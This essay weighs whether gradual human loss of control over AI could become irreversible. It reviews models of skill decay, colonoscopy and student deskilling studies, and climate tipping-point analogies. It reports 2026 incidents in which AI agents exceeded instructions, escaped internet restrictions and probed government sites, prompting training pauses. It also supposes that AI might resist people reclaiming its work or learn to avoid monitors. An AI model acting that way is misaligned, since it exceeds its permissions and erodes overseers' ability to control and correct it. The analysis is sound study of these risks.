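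Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people would find it harder to coordinate, rather than simply assuming that they would fail. These include corporate lobbying, stronger surveillance and AI's influence on what people believe. They also think that people can still intervene. But they do not show that these pressures would outweigh the resistance Jedlička describes, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that in advance. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that people will be unable to take control back more than it weakens the explanation of how that could happen.

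The historical cases do not settle the question either. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. Jedlička also accepts that people could lose control permanently.

People are most likely to resist delegation when they can see what they are losing. A dismissed worker knows at once, but a minister who accepts more and more advice from an AI system may not notice any loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Protests over jobs could slow delegation in general, but they might not affect the offices where people have stopped making decisions themselves.

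### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, and in each case people stopped them. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also introduced automated monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

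After incidents of its own, Anthropic paused some of its work and then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Separately, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

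These cases are good evidence that developers can still regain control of a single system, though not smoothly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It has since said that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

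### From one system to a whole society

When OpenAI stopped its agents, it owned the computers, it employed people who understood the systems, and nobody outside the company relied on the training run. A government that wanted to withdraw AI from its hospitals or tax offices might have none of these advantages. OpenAI's earlier withdrawal of GPT-4o was slightly closer to that situation because people were using the model, and OpenAI backed down.

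*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused twice in three months, even though it says pausing puts it at a competitive disadvantage. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, and a company that can pause for that long might not be able to pause for a year.

Attempts at a joint slowdown had made limited progress by the autumn. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the companies also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing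 its lead over China.

A successful pause also doesn't show that there is still time to solve the wider problem. Russell describes a hidden point of no return, which people pass when the time left before they lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to learn how to keep it. Developers could keep stopping every misbehaving agent for years after that point. Russell says most people he talks to believe it has already passed, but he is reporting private opinions, not a measurement.

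To learn how much they depend on an AI system, people would have to test whether they can do the work without it, rather than whether its off switch works. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes starting from what humans want to keep doing instead of from what AI can do. A government could apply this by choosing functions its staff must always be able to perform, such as paying pensions or running a power grid, and having them do so without AI for a week. If they failed, the government would know which skills and systems to rebuild while it still had working AI to rely on.

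## Is there evidence of a threshold in delegation, or only of gradual loss?

A few studies have found that some people do worse without AI after they have worked with it. No study has found a threshold beyond which such a loss continues by itself. The published thresholds come from mathematical models, so their credibility depends on the models' assumptions.

### A model with two stable states

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a society with two quantities. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people give to AI. The two change over time as follows:

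dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation is learning minus forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the learning term contains 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach full competence. The small number ε, which the paper sets at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start learning. Forgetting grows with delegation. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β.

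In the second equation, K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more as long as the AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the gap. The last term, with strength δ, represents social pressure to delegate when people see others doing it. Together the equations form an amplifying feedback. Delegation reduces people's skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

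As long as K is below 1, the model is bistable, like the simple climate equation. In one stable state, people have full capability and delegate nothing. In the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. Which state a society reaches depends on where it starts. With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI capability of 0.85, a society that starts with a capability of 0.95 and 2% of its tasks delegated ends up with full capability, while one that starts at 0.8 with 10% delegated ends up fully dependent. Once K reaches 1, the full-capability state is no longer stable, and every society that delegates at all becomes dependent.

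### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues nevertheless put the critical AI capability at about 0.85, not 1. The lower figure comes from simulations of 100 people whose skills and habits vary at random. They ran 50 simulations for each of 50 values of K and recorded average capability at the end.

| AI capability K | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
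| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The critical value is the point where capability falls most steeply. It varied between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues changed other parameters. They attribute the difference from 1 to noise-induced tipping into the dependent state.

The threshold also depends on where the society starts. The simulated people begin with an average capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks, so an AI with a capability of 0.85 is already better than most of them. According to the paper, a society that starts at 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks stays near full capability in the equations for every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore applies to one imagined society, and a more skilled or more cautious one would have a higher threshold.

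To compare real AI systems with the critical value, the team divided their scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 0.86. By this measure AI passed the critical value more than three years ago, although a lower estimate of GPT-4's law exam result would reduce its average to 0.83. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, averaged 0.96.

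It is hard to say what should have happened since. The model does not predict when a collapse would become visible, because the steps in its simulation have no fixed length in months or years. An exam score is also a poor guide to how much of a doctor's or lawyer's work people will hand over, and Park and colleagues treat their ratios as upper bounds. They say the evidence supports the rates of decay in their model but not its two stable states or its threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

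Their largest data set cannot test the threshold either. They fitted the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation fit closely with three parameters, but nearly all of the scores predate AI chatbots, and the team thinks that tools such as calculators stay in the safe region of the model. The decline in scores probably has other causes too. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

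### Is the loss permanent in this model?

Park and colleagues describe full dependence as practically irreversible. Their equations can test this claim. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero and only the learning term remains:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The right-hand side is positive at every capability below 1, so people always recover. Starting from no skill, the time they need to reach a capability of H is

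t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, half of full capability returns after about 4.6/α, or 92 units of time at the standard learning rate of α = 0.05. But the paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units, which is consistent with a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α.

The longer figure is based on learning staying as slow as it is at the start. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and H + ε at first doubles about every 14 units. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which matches the direct calculation if people start at a capability of 0.01 and recover to 0.5.

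So in this model, the loss lasts mainly because delegation does not fall. In the second equation, D rises whenever the AI is better than people. Once everyone delegates everything, social pressure alone keeps D at 1, even if K drops to zero and the AI can do none of the work. Real people would presumably stop delegating then, so the loss would be permanent only if something outside the model prevented them, such as the political and economic obstacles to taking back control.

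Recovery can still take a very long time if learning is slow. The fit to the mathematics scores gives a learning rate of only 0.013. If the unit of time is a year, recovering half of full capability from nothing would take about 350 years. But children start with almost no mathematics and learn most of what adults know in about a decade, so people with good teachers must learn faster than this. The estimate might be more accurate for a society that had also lost its teachers.

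Total loss is also an extreme starting point. At the rates Park and colleagues fitted, again in years, ten years of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of capability, and people starting from the 2003 average would regain it in about eight years. Park and colleagues write, however, that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

Partial delegation does less damage in the simulations. With AI capability at 0.9, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI ended with a capability of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for those with no such rule. At 40%, they ended with 0.53. Human capability rose smoothly with practice, without a sudden jump at any level.

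One objection is that people who delegate one skill can spend the time they save on another. In a version of the model with two skills, used to test this, total capability rose slightly if the AI was good at only one of them, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both.

### Two other assumptions that produce a threshold

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring. They diagnose faults, try alternatives and correct their own errors. An AI system that supplies the answer at once compresses this exploration, and the ability declines. The equation is

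dz/dt = ηs·zᵞ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is the ability, s is the amount of exploration, and η and ρ are the rates of rebuilding and decay. The exponent γ (unrelated to the γ in the previous model) determines whether there is a threshold. If γ is 1, people with a tenth of the ability have a tenth of the base to rebuild from, much as in the model by Park and colleagues, but if γ is 2, they have only a hundredth. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, because people who have lost most of an ability have usually also lost the mentors, routines and shared memory that would help them rebuild it.

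This assumption produces true hysteresis. In Battu's example, γ is 2 and the high-ability state disappears when AI use passes 58% of its maximum. If people later give up AI entirely, they recover only if their ability is still above about 5% of its maximum. Below that, ability decays faster than it is rebuilt and eventually disappears, even though exploration is back at its old level. Retraining could lift people above the threshold, after which they would keep improving without further help.

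Battu did not fit the numbers to data, so neither percentage is a forecast. If γ is below 1, recovery is smooth and there is no trap. In the model, AI can also raise ability instead of eroding it if it increases exploration, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before answering.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* has a simpler equation for a government's capacity to make its own decisions. Delegation and disuse each reduce that capacity by a percentage every year. At the standard rates of 8% for delegation and 9% for disuse, a government that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year and has about 5% of its original capacity left after 16 years.

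The equation has no term that lets capacity grow, so the loss is irreversible by assumption. The threshold, a level below which rebuilding supposedly costs too much, is also an assumption, and nothing in the equation changes when capacity falls below it. The government reaches this level after 8 to 12 years at the fastest rates the paper considers, 15 to 20 at the standard rates and 40 to 50 at the slowest. The paper treats the appearance of a threshold in all three cases as a sign of robustness, but a quantity that can only shrink will eventually fall below any level above zero.

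| Model | What produces the threshold | What happens if delegation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | People delegate more as they fall behind the AI and as others delegate | Capability recovers from any level |
| Battu | Rebuilding becomes disproportionately harder as ability falls | Ability recovers only from above a minimum level |
| *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* | The paper sets a level below which rebuilding costs too much | Capacity never grows back |

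Battu's assumption is the most interesting of the three because it is plausible for some skills and researchers could measure whether it holds. It would probably be false for a single doctor who has fallen out of practice, since colleagues and textbooks are still there, but it could be true for a profession that has stopped training new members.

A threshold might also lie in institutions rather than skills. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models companies that keep people ready to take over from an AI system and promise large damages if this backup fails. The promise assures customers that the backup is real, but courts enforce large promises only if they see a market for human backup worth protecting. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the promises shrink, the market disappears and courts no longer have a reason to enforce large promises. In the model, courts do not start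 enforcing them again when insurance returns, unless random variation is large enough to restore the old rule. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised an interest in protecting such a market, so this threshold is hypothetical too.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after the clinics had got used to the tool, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

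This appears to be the clinical study that the International AI Safety Report describes as showing a drop of about 6%, but the drop was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. The clinics switched the AI tool on for some days and off for others, so the study measured the doctors' unaided performance while they were still using AI on other days. It therefore cannot show whether performance recovers after they stop using it.

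AI may not have caused the whole drop. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that this extra workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues list the workload as a limitation, along with possible differences between patients. They adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop.

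The drop was also uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had started with a few unusually good months. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and those are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

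Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies over the three phases.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
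|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a loss as large in relative terms as the Polish one, but not a fall of up to about five percentage points. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they had about 17 months more experience in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

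Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial cannot confirm this, because it did not measure how the doctors performed without AI during the phase when they were using it. The Norwegian doctors may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any.

The Polish doctors may have lost motivation and focus rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this happens to people who get used to AI and then work without it. Such a loss could be reversed more quickly than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma, which a doctor would have to relearn. Park and colleagues assume that the doctors forgot when they turn the Polish result into a forgetting rate of 2% a week, which would halve unaided performance in about 35 weeks.

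By contrast, Pedersen and colleagues describe a longer, three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced it, and the best doctors improved. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, but a halving of performance within a year would have been hard to miss. In a retrospective study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that training with AI improved trainees' later work.

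### Students, programmers and pilots

The research on students and programmers is mostly about people learning less of a skill, rather than losing one they already had. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which students practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did no worse than the comparison group.

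The 17% is a difference between two groups of students, and the simplest explanation is that those who got answers from GPT-4 learned less in the first place. Park and colleagues treat it as forgetting. They also write that the students who received hints "recovered fully", although by their own description those students had no decline to recover from. The experiment supports the idea that practice matters, but it is not evidence about recovery.

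Software engineers showed a similar pattern in a trial by Anthropic, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). Fifty-two engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI system's work.

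The figures for pilots are the weakest. Park and colleagues report that 38% of airline pilots in a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator. They convert this into a 38% loss of capability over a 20-year career, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the failure rate doesn't measure how much skill pilots have lost on average. If the pass mark is close to a typical pilot's level, a small decline can make many pilots fail.

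Park and colleagues treat navigation in a similar way. They cite a study of people who used GPS for three years, which found that heavier users had a larger decline in spatial memory, with a correlation of −0.68. They take this to be consistent with a 30% loss, but a correlation measures only how closely two things vary together, so it can't show how large the decline was. The forgetting rates for pilots and GPS users are therefore little more than guesses, although Park and colleagues regard them as the part of their model that the evidence supports.

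### How to tell a threshold from steady decline

While people are losing a skill, a threshold and a steady decline can look the same. Even a sudden drop in the number of people who pass a test would not prove there is a threshold, because a small loss of skill can push many people below the pass mark at once. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring the skill after people stop using AI.

Suppose two groups have fallen to 6% and 4% of full ability, and both give up AI. In the model by Park and colleagues, with the standard learning rate, the first group returns to half of full ability after about 52 units of time and the second after about 59. In Battu's example, the threshold lies between these two levels, so the first group recovers almost completely while the second continues to decline. Evidence of a threshold would therefore be people with nearly the same ability moving in opposite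 directions under the same conditions.

Battu proposes an experiment that could test for this. Researchers would randomly assign teams to different patterns of AI use that end at the same level. Some teams would use AI lightly throughout, while others would use it heavily for months before cutting back. All the teams would then do unfamiliar tasks without AI. If only current AI use matters, they should do equally well.

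If the heavy users do worse, their history matters, but they might just be recovering slowly. To find out, researchers would have to follow them until the gap either closed or stopped closing, and retrain a random half of them. If there is no threshold, all the teams should eventually catch up, and retraining should only help them do so sooner. If there is a threshold, teams that remain below it should not catch up, while retrained teams that rise above it should keep improving after the training ends.

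Comparing how teams recover after different lengths of AI use would also help distinguish gradual loss from a threshold. If the loss is gradual, each extra month of use should make recovery take slightly longer. If there is a threshold, teams should recover after use up to some length but not after longer use.

Detecting a threshold before anyone crosses it would be safer. Battu's model shows the same critical slowing down as a climate system near a fold. A hospital could look for this slowing by switching its AI off for a week every few months and recording how quickly unaided detection returns to normal. A recovery that takes longer each year would be a warning. A short dip that always ends after the same few days would suggest lapses of attention.

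These tests would need to cover whole organisations as well as individuals. The studies so far follow individual professionals and students for hours, months or at most a few years, almost always with skilled colleagues nearby. Battu expects a threshold because that support disappears. The closest case is a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of a group of accountants who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A test of Battu's assumption would compare how quickly such groups relearn their work with and without a colleague who remembers how to do it.

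## Do the two kinds of irreversibility have the same structure?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the build-up of AI harms as "structurally akin" to the rise in greenhouse gases. One emission hardly matters, but many together can change the climate, perhaps irreversibly, and Kasirzadeh thinks small AI harms could add up in the same way. The comparison works better for how the two problems build up than for what would make the damage permanent.

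### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, this happens in one abrupt event. A superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, for example, might seize the world's resources to do so. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

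Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake videos have destroyed trust in the news. Society survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too weak and distrustful to organise a joint response.

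The buildup of greenhouse gases resembles the first part of this story but not the collapse, because warming rises roughly in step with total emissions and needs no triggering event. The collapse is more like noise-induced tipping, in which a chance disturbance tips a system that has already lost stability. A closer climate parallel would therefore be an ocean current weakened by warming and then tipped by a few unusual years.

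Kasirzadeh refers repeatedly to critical thresholds without specifying their values, and uses the term in two senses. In one note, a threshold is the point where damping feedbacks can no longer contain an escalating process, which is close to what climate scientists mean. In another, a threshold is something to be set, partly by expert consensus, and updated regularly as society changes. That kind of threshold would be a policy benchmark, unlike the temperature at which Greenland's ice sheet tips, which experts can re-estimate but not choose.

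Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

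The accumulative hypothesis also describes a different outcome from gradual disempowerment. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which the economy grows fast, crime falls and public services improve, while people have less and less say in any of it. This can happen without visible harm accumulating.

### The comparison feature by feature

| | Climate tipping | Gradual loss of control over AI |
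|---|---|---|
| **What accumulates** | Greenhouse gases | Delegated decisions, lost skills, systems built around AI |
| **What amplifies it** | Physical feedbacks, such as an ice sheet sinking into warmer air | Competition, dependence, and lobbying by those who profit |
| **How long effects take** | About a decade for reefs, thousands of years for ice sheets | Unknown |
| **What people lose** | Ice, reefs, forests or a current | The ability to direct their institutions |
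| **Who could reverse it** | Governments and companies, by cutting emissions, though often too late for the system that tipped | The same people whose influence is shrinking |
| **How good the evidence is** | Measurements, physics and past climates, with uncertain thresholds | Small studies of skills, historical parallels and untested models |

Scientists can measure the build-up of carbon dioxide as a single number, in parts per million, but delegation has no such unit. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for each part of society. They suggest AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes for the economy; the share of popular content that AI produces for culture; and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, for politics. These measures could move in different directions, and nobody knows how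 to combine them.

The two also differ in what allows time to reverse course. An ice sheet responds so slowly that warming can exceed its threshold for a long time without tipping it. Delegation may allow a similar grace period, but its length would depend on how long people who can do the work remain available. If a tax office hands its work to software, its former clerks could come back for perhaps another 20 years. After that, the office would have to train new clerks without anyone who had done the job.

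### What remains after people stop

If people stopped all emissions tomorrow, the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warm for centuries, whatever anyone decided. Delegating decisions to AI, by contrast, needs constant upkeep. People have to pay for the computers, renew the contracts and act on the software's recommendations, and if they all stopped, the delegation would end that day. On this view, it is a mistake to call delegation irreversible, because it is a policy that people continue out of habit rather than a physical fact.

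But delegation has effects that remain after the software is switched off. A tax law that only software can apply stays in force, and a hospital that stopped training radiologists ten years ago still has none. These effects are the counterpart to carbon dioxide in the air. They probably last for years or decades instead of centuries, and people can shorten that time by spending more on training and rebuilding. People could also remove carbon dioxide from the air, but not yet cheaply on the scale required.

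Something that needs upkeep can also be dangerous to stop. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would not remove the greenhouse gases, so the cooling would last only as long as the spraying. If a war or an accident interrupted the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive abruptly, which researchers call termination shock. Kemp, Xu and colleagues think this risk could make the worst case with spraying worse than the warming itself, even if the typical outcome were better.

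Dependence on AI looks more like this spraying programme than like an ice sheet. Ports and banks that can't run without AI would fail if someone switched it off suddenly, just as temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped. The safe way out of either is to withdraw slowly while removing the reason for the dependence, by taking carbon dioxide out of the air or by retraining staff. Both exits are possible but easily disrupted, because they take decades of steady government.

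### Whether people can still respond

People can still act on the climate after an ice sheet is lost. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research organisation, argues in *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) that "humanity will always have chief agency over the climate". The essay says researchers have identified no approaching global tipping point beyond which people could not stop the warming. Thawing permafrost and dying forest add to warming, but much less than people's choices about energy and land do.

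The claim is about how much the planet warms in total. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that many effects will be irreversible within a human lifetime, and says the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica may have a real threshold. If that ice is lost, people can't restore it by lowering the temperature a little. They can still limit further warming, build sea walls and move cities inland.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and reliably achieve them. This requires people to notice what is happening, decide what to do and then act. Rising seas put some goals out of reach, such as keeping a low-lying city dry, but people can still notice, decide and act. Loss of control over AI would take away that ability. This would happen if officials saw only what an AI system reported, chose from the options it offered and had no staff to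 carry out anything else.

Severe climate damage could break that loop as well. Kemp and colleagues warn that warming might overwhelm societies' capacity to adapt and "irrevocably undermine humanity's ability to recover" from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. In one of their scenarios, with fairly high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of these places already have unstable governments. Kemp and colleagues also cite an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four main maize regions rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C.

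Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, object that this scenario assumes the world in 2100 still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. They consider 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming a more plausible range for high emissions. Projected economic damage at that level is roughly 2 to 15% of global GDP in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then.

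In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that catastrophe does not require extreme emissions. It could also come from the climate's response to emissions, the impacts, fragile societies or people's reactions. If emissions and each of these four other layers had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that at least one failed would still be about 5%. The 99% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats any single failure as a catastrophe, but high emissions might not be catastrophic if societies coped well with the result.

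So climate change and AI differ here, but not completely. Warming could weaken people's ability to respond as a side effect of great damage, which would be obvious long before that ability weakened. In gradual disempowerment, people lose the ability directly, and they could lose it while everything seemed to be going well. The income forecast in Burgess and colleagues' letter illustrates the difference. A society that is twice as rich can afford sea walls and air conditioning, so growth is good evidence that people will be able to cope with warming. But it is weak evidence that they will still be in charge, because Kulveit and colleagues expect fast growth to hide the loss of control.

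The word "always" in the Breakthrough Institute's claim also depends on people keeping control of their economies. If they lost control over AI, they would no longer decide how much coal to burn.

### Whether anything fights the reversal

A lost ice sheet would grow back if the climate became cold enough for long enough, and the ice would do nothing to prevent this. An AI system, by contrast, might act against people trying to take over its work, because staying in operation helps with almost any task. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against assuming that every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. Whether a system does so depends on its goals, its abilities and the limits people place on it.

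Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to resist, since the people who profit from them, such as the "AI-loyalists" Jedlička imagines, could resist instead. Jedlička also notes that technologies often become entrenched for reasons other than being better. Organisations have already spent the money, built their routines around the product and signed contracts with others that use it.

Climate policy has faced the same kind of opposition. Oil and coal companies lobby governments and have helped to delay emissions cuts for decades. The political struggle over delegation to AI might therefore resemble the one over emissions.

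The two kinds of irreversibility still differ because an opponent can adapt. Engineers can calculate how much cooling would save a glacier without having to account for deliberate resistance. A company facing new limits on AI can move to another country, and a capable AI agent might learn to avoid a monitor. But people can also bargain with a company or split it from its allies, which they can't do with a glacier.

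### What the thresholds rest on

Scientists can check for a climate threshold in several independent ways, as they have for Greenland with physics, ice models and evidence from past warm periods. Kemp and colleagues point out that abrupt changes are visible in the geological record. Researchers who study delegation to AI have no earlier case to examine, because no society has handed its main decisions to AI. The thresholds in the published models of delegation come from equations the modelers chose.

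Some of those thresholds differ in kind from climate thresholds. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* places its "reversibility threshold" at the point where rebuilding human skills would cost so much that institutions would rationally prefer to keep using AI. That point depends partly on how fast AI improves, so a government could cross it without losing any skilled officials, because AI had become so much cheaper.

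The contrast with climate is weaker for the Amazon, whose threshold also moves with people's choices, and for the Atlantic current, whose threshold is very uncertain. It may also be possible to find thresholds in societies. Kemp and colleagues cite some evidence that past societies recovered more slowly from disturbances shortly before they collapsed, which is the warning sign that climate scientists look for near a fold. They add that researchers should be careful about drawing lessons from premodern cases.

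Even a sudden deterioration would not prove that a threshold existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* illustrates this with a smooth S-shaped curve:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here u combines factors such as how much access AI systems have and how weak the safeguards are, and σ is the resulting risk score. When u rises from −2 to 2, the score jumps from 0.12 to 0.88, which someone living through it might call a tipping point. But if u goes back to −2, the score returns to 0.12 along the same curve. The change is steep but entirely reversible, so we can't tell from how fast control deteriorates whether the loss will last.

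### Three ways a loss can become permanent

Most discussion of tipping points is based on a fold with hysteresis. In modelling that Kemp and colleagues cite, about 2 °C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and returning to today's temperature does not restore it. People could in principle still restore the ice by making the world much colder.

Steady accumulation can also make a loss last, and it needs no threshold. In a simple version, the amount S of some lasting damage changes as

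dS/dt = E − S/τ

where E is the amount that people add each year and τ is the average time that a unit of damage lasts. Suppose people add one unit a year for 50 years and then stop. If τ is 10 years, the damage reaches about 10 units, and less than 1% of it is left after another 50 years. If τ is 500 years, the damage reaches about 48 units, and 90% of it is still there 50 years later. No year in either case is a turning point. (Carbon dioxide follows a more complicated course, because some of it leaves the air much faster than the rest.)

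When nothing repairs the damage, τ is infinite. Park and colleagues compare dependence on AI to the history of *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its hosts supply much of what it needs, and over 200 to 250 million years it has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes. The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because people can relearn a lost skill and *Buchnera* has no similar way to recover a lost gene.

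A loss can also become permanent because it removes whoever could have reversed it. In March 1933, the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and the Reichstag renewed it. There was always a legal way to reverse this, and it would have taken almost no effort, but the people who would have used it were dead, imprisoned, in exile or powerless.

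The Reichstag also kept meeting, so anyone looking only at the institutions would have seen a parliament. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a milder version of this for AI, called legitimacy laundering. A government sets up official channels for objecting to automated decisions. The channels change little, but they make the system look accountable, so the government feels free to delegate more.

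| What makes the loss permanent | Does it need a threshold? | What could undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fold with hysteresis | Yes | Reversing the forcing by more than the original change | West Antarctic ice sheet |
| Steady accumulation | No | Waiting, or removing what has built up | Carbon dioxide in the air |
| Loss of whoever could reverse it | Not necessarily | Somebody else with the power to act | Germany after 1933 |

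### Which structure the gradual AI argument needs

Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have found a tipping point, and they list the location of key thresholds as a question for future research. They argue that each loss of influence makes others more likely, as when companies use their profits to weaken the laws that limit them, but this feedback may not be strong enough to create a fold. They conclude that gradual disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", meaning that those who could reverse it may lose the ability to do so.

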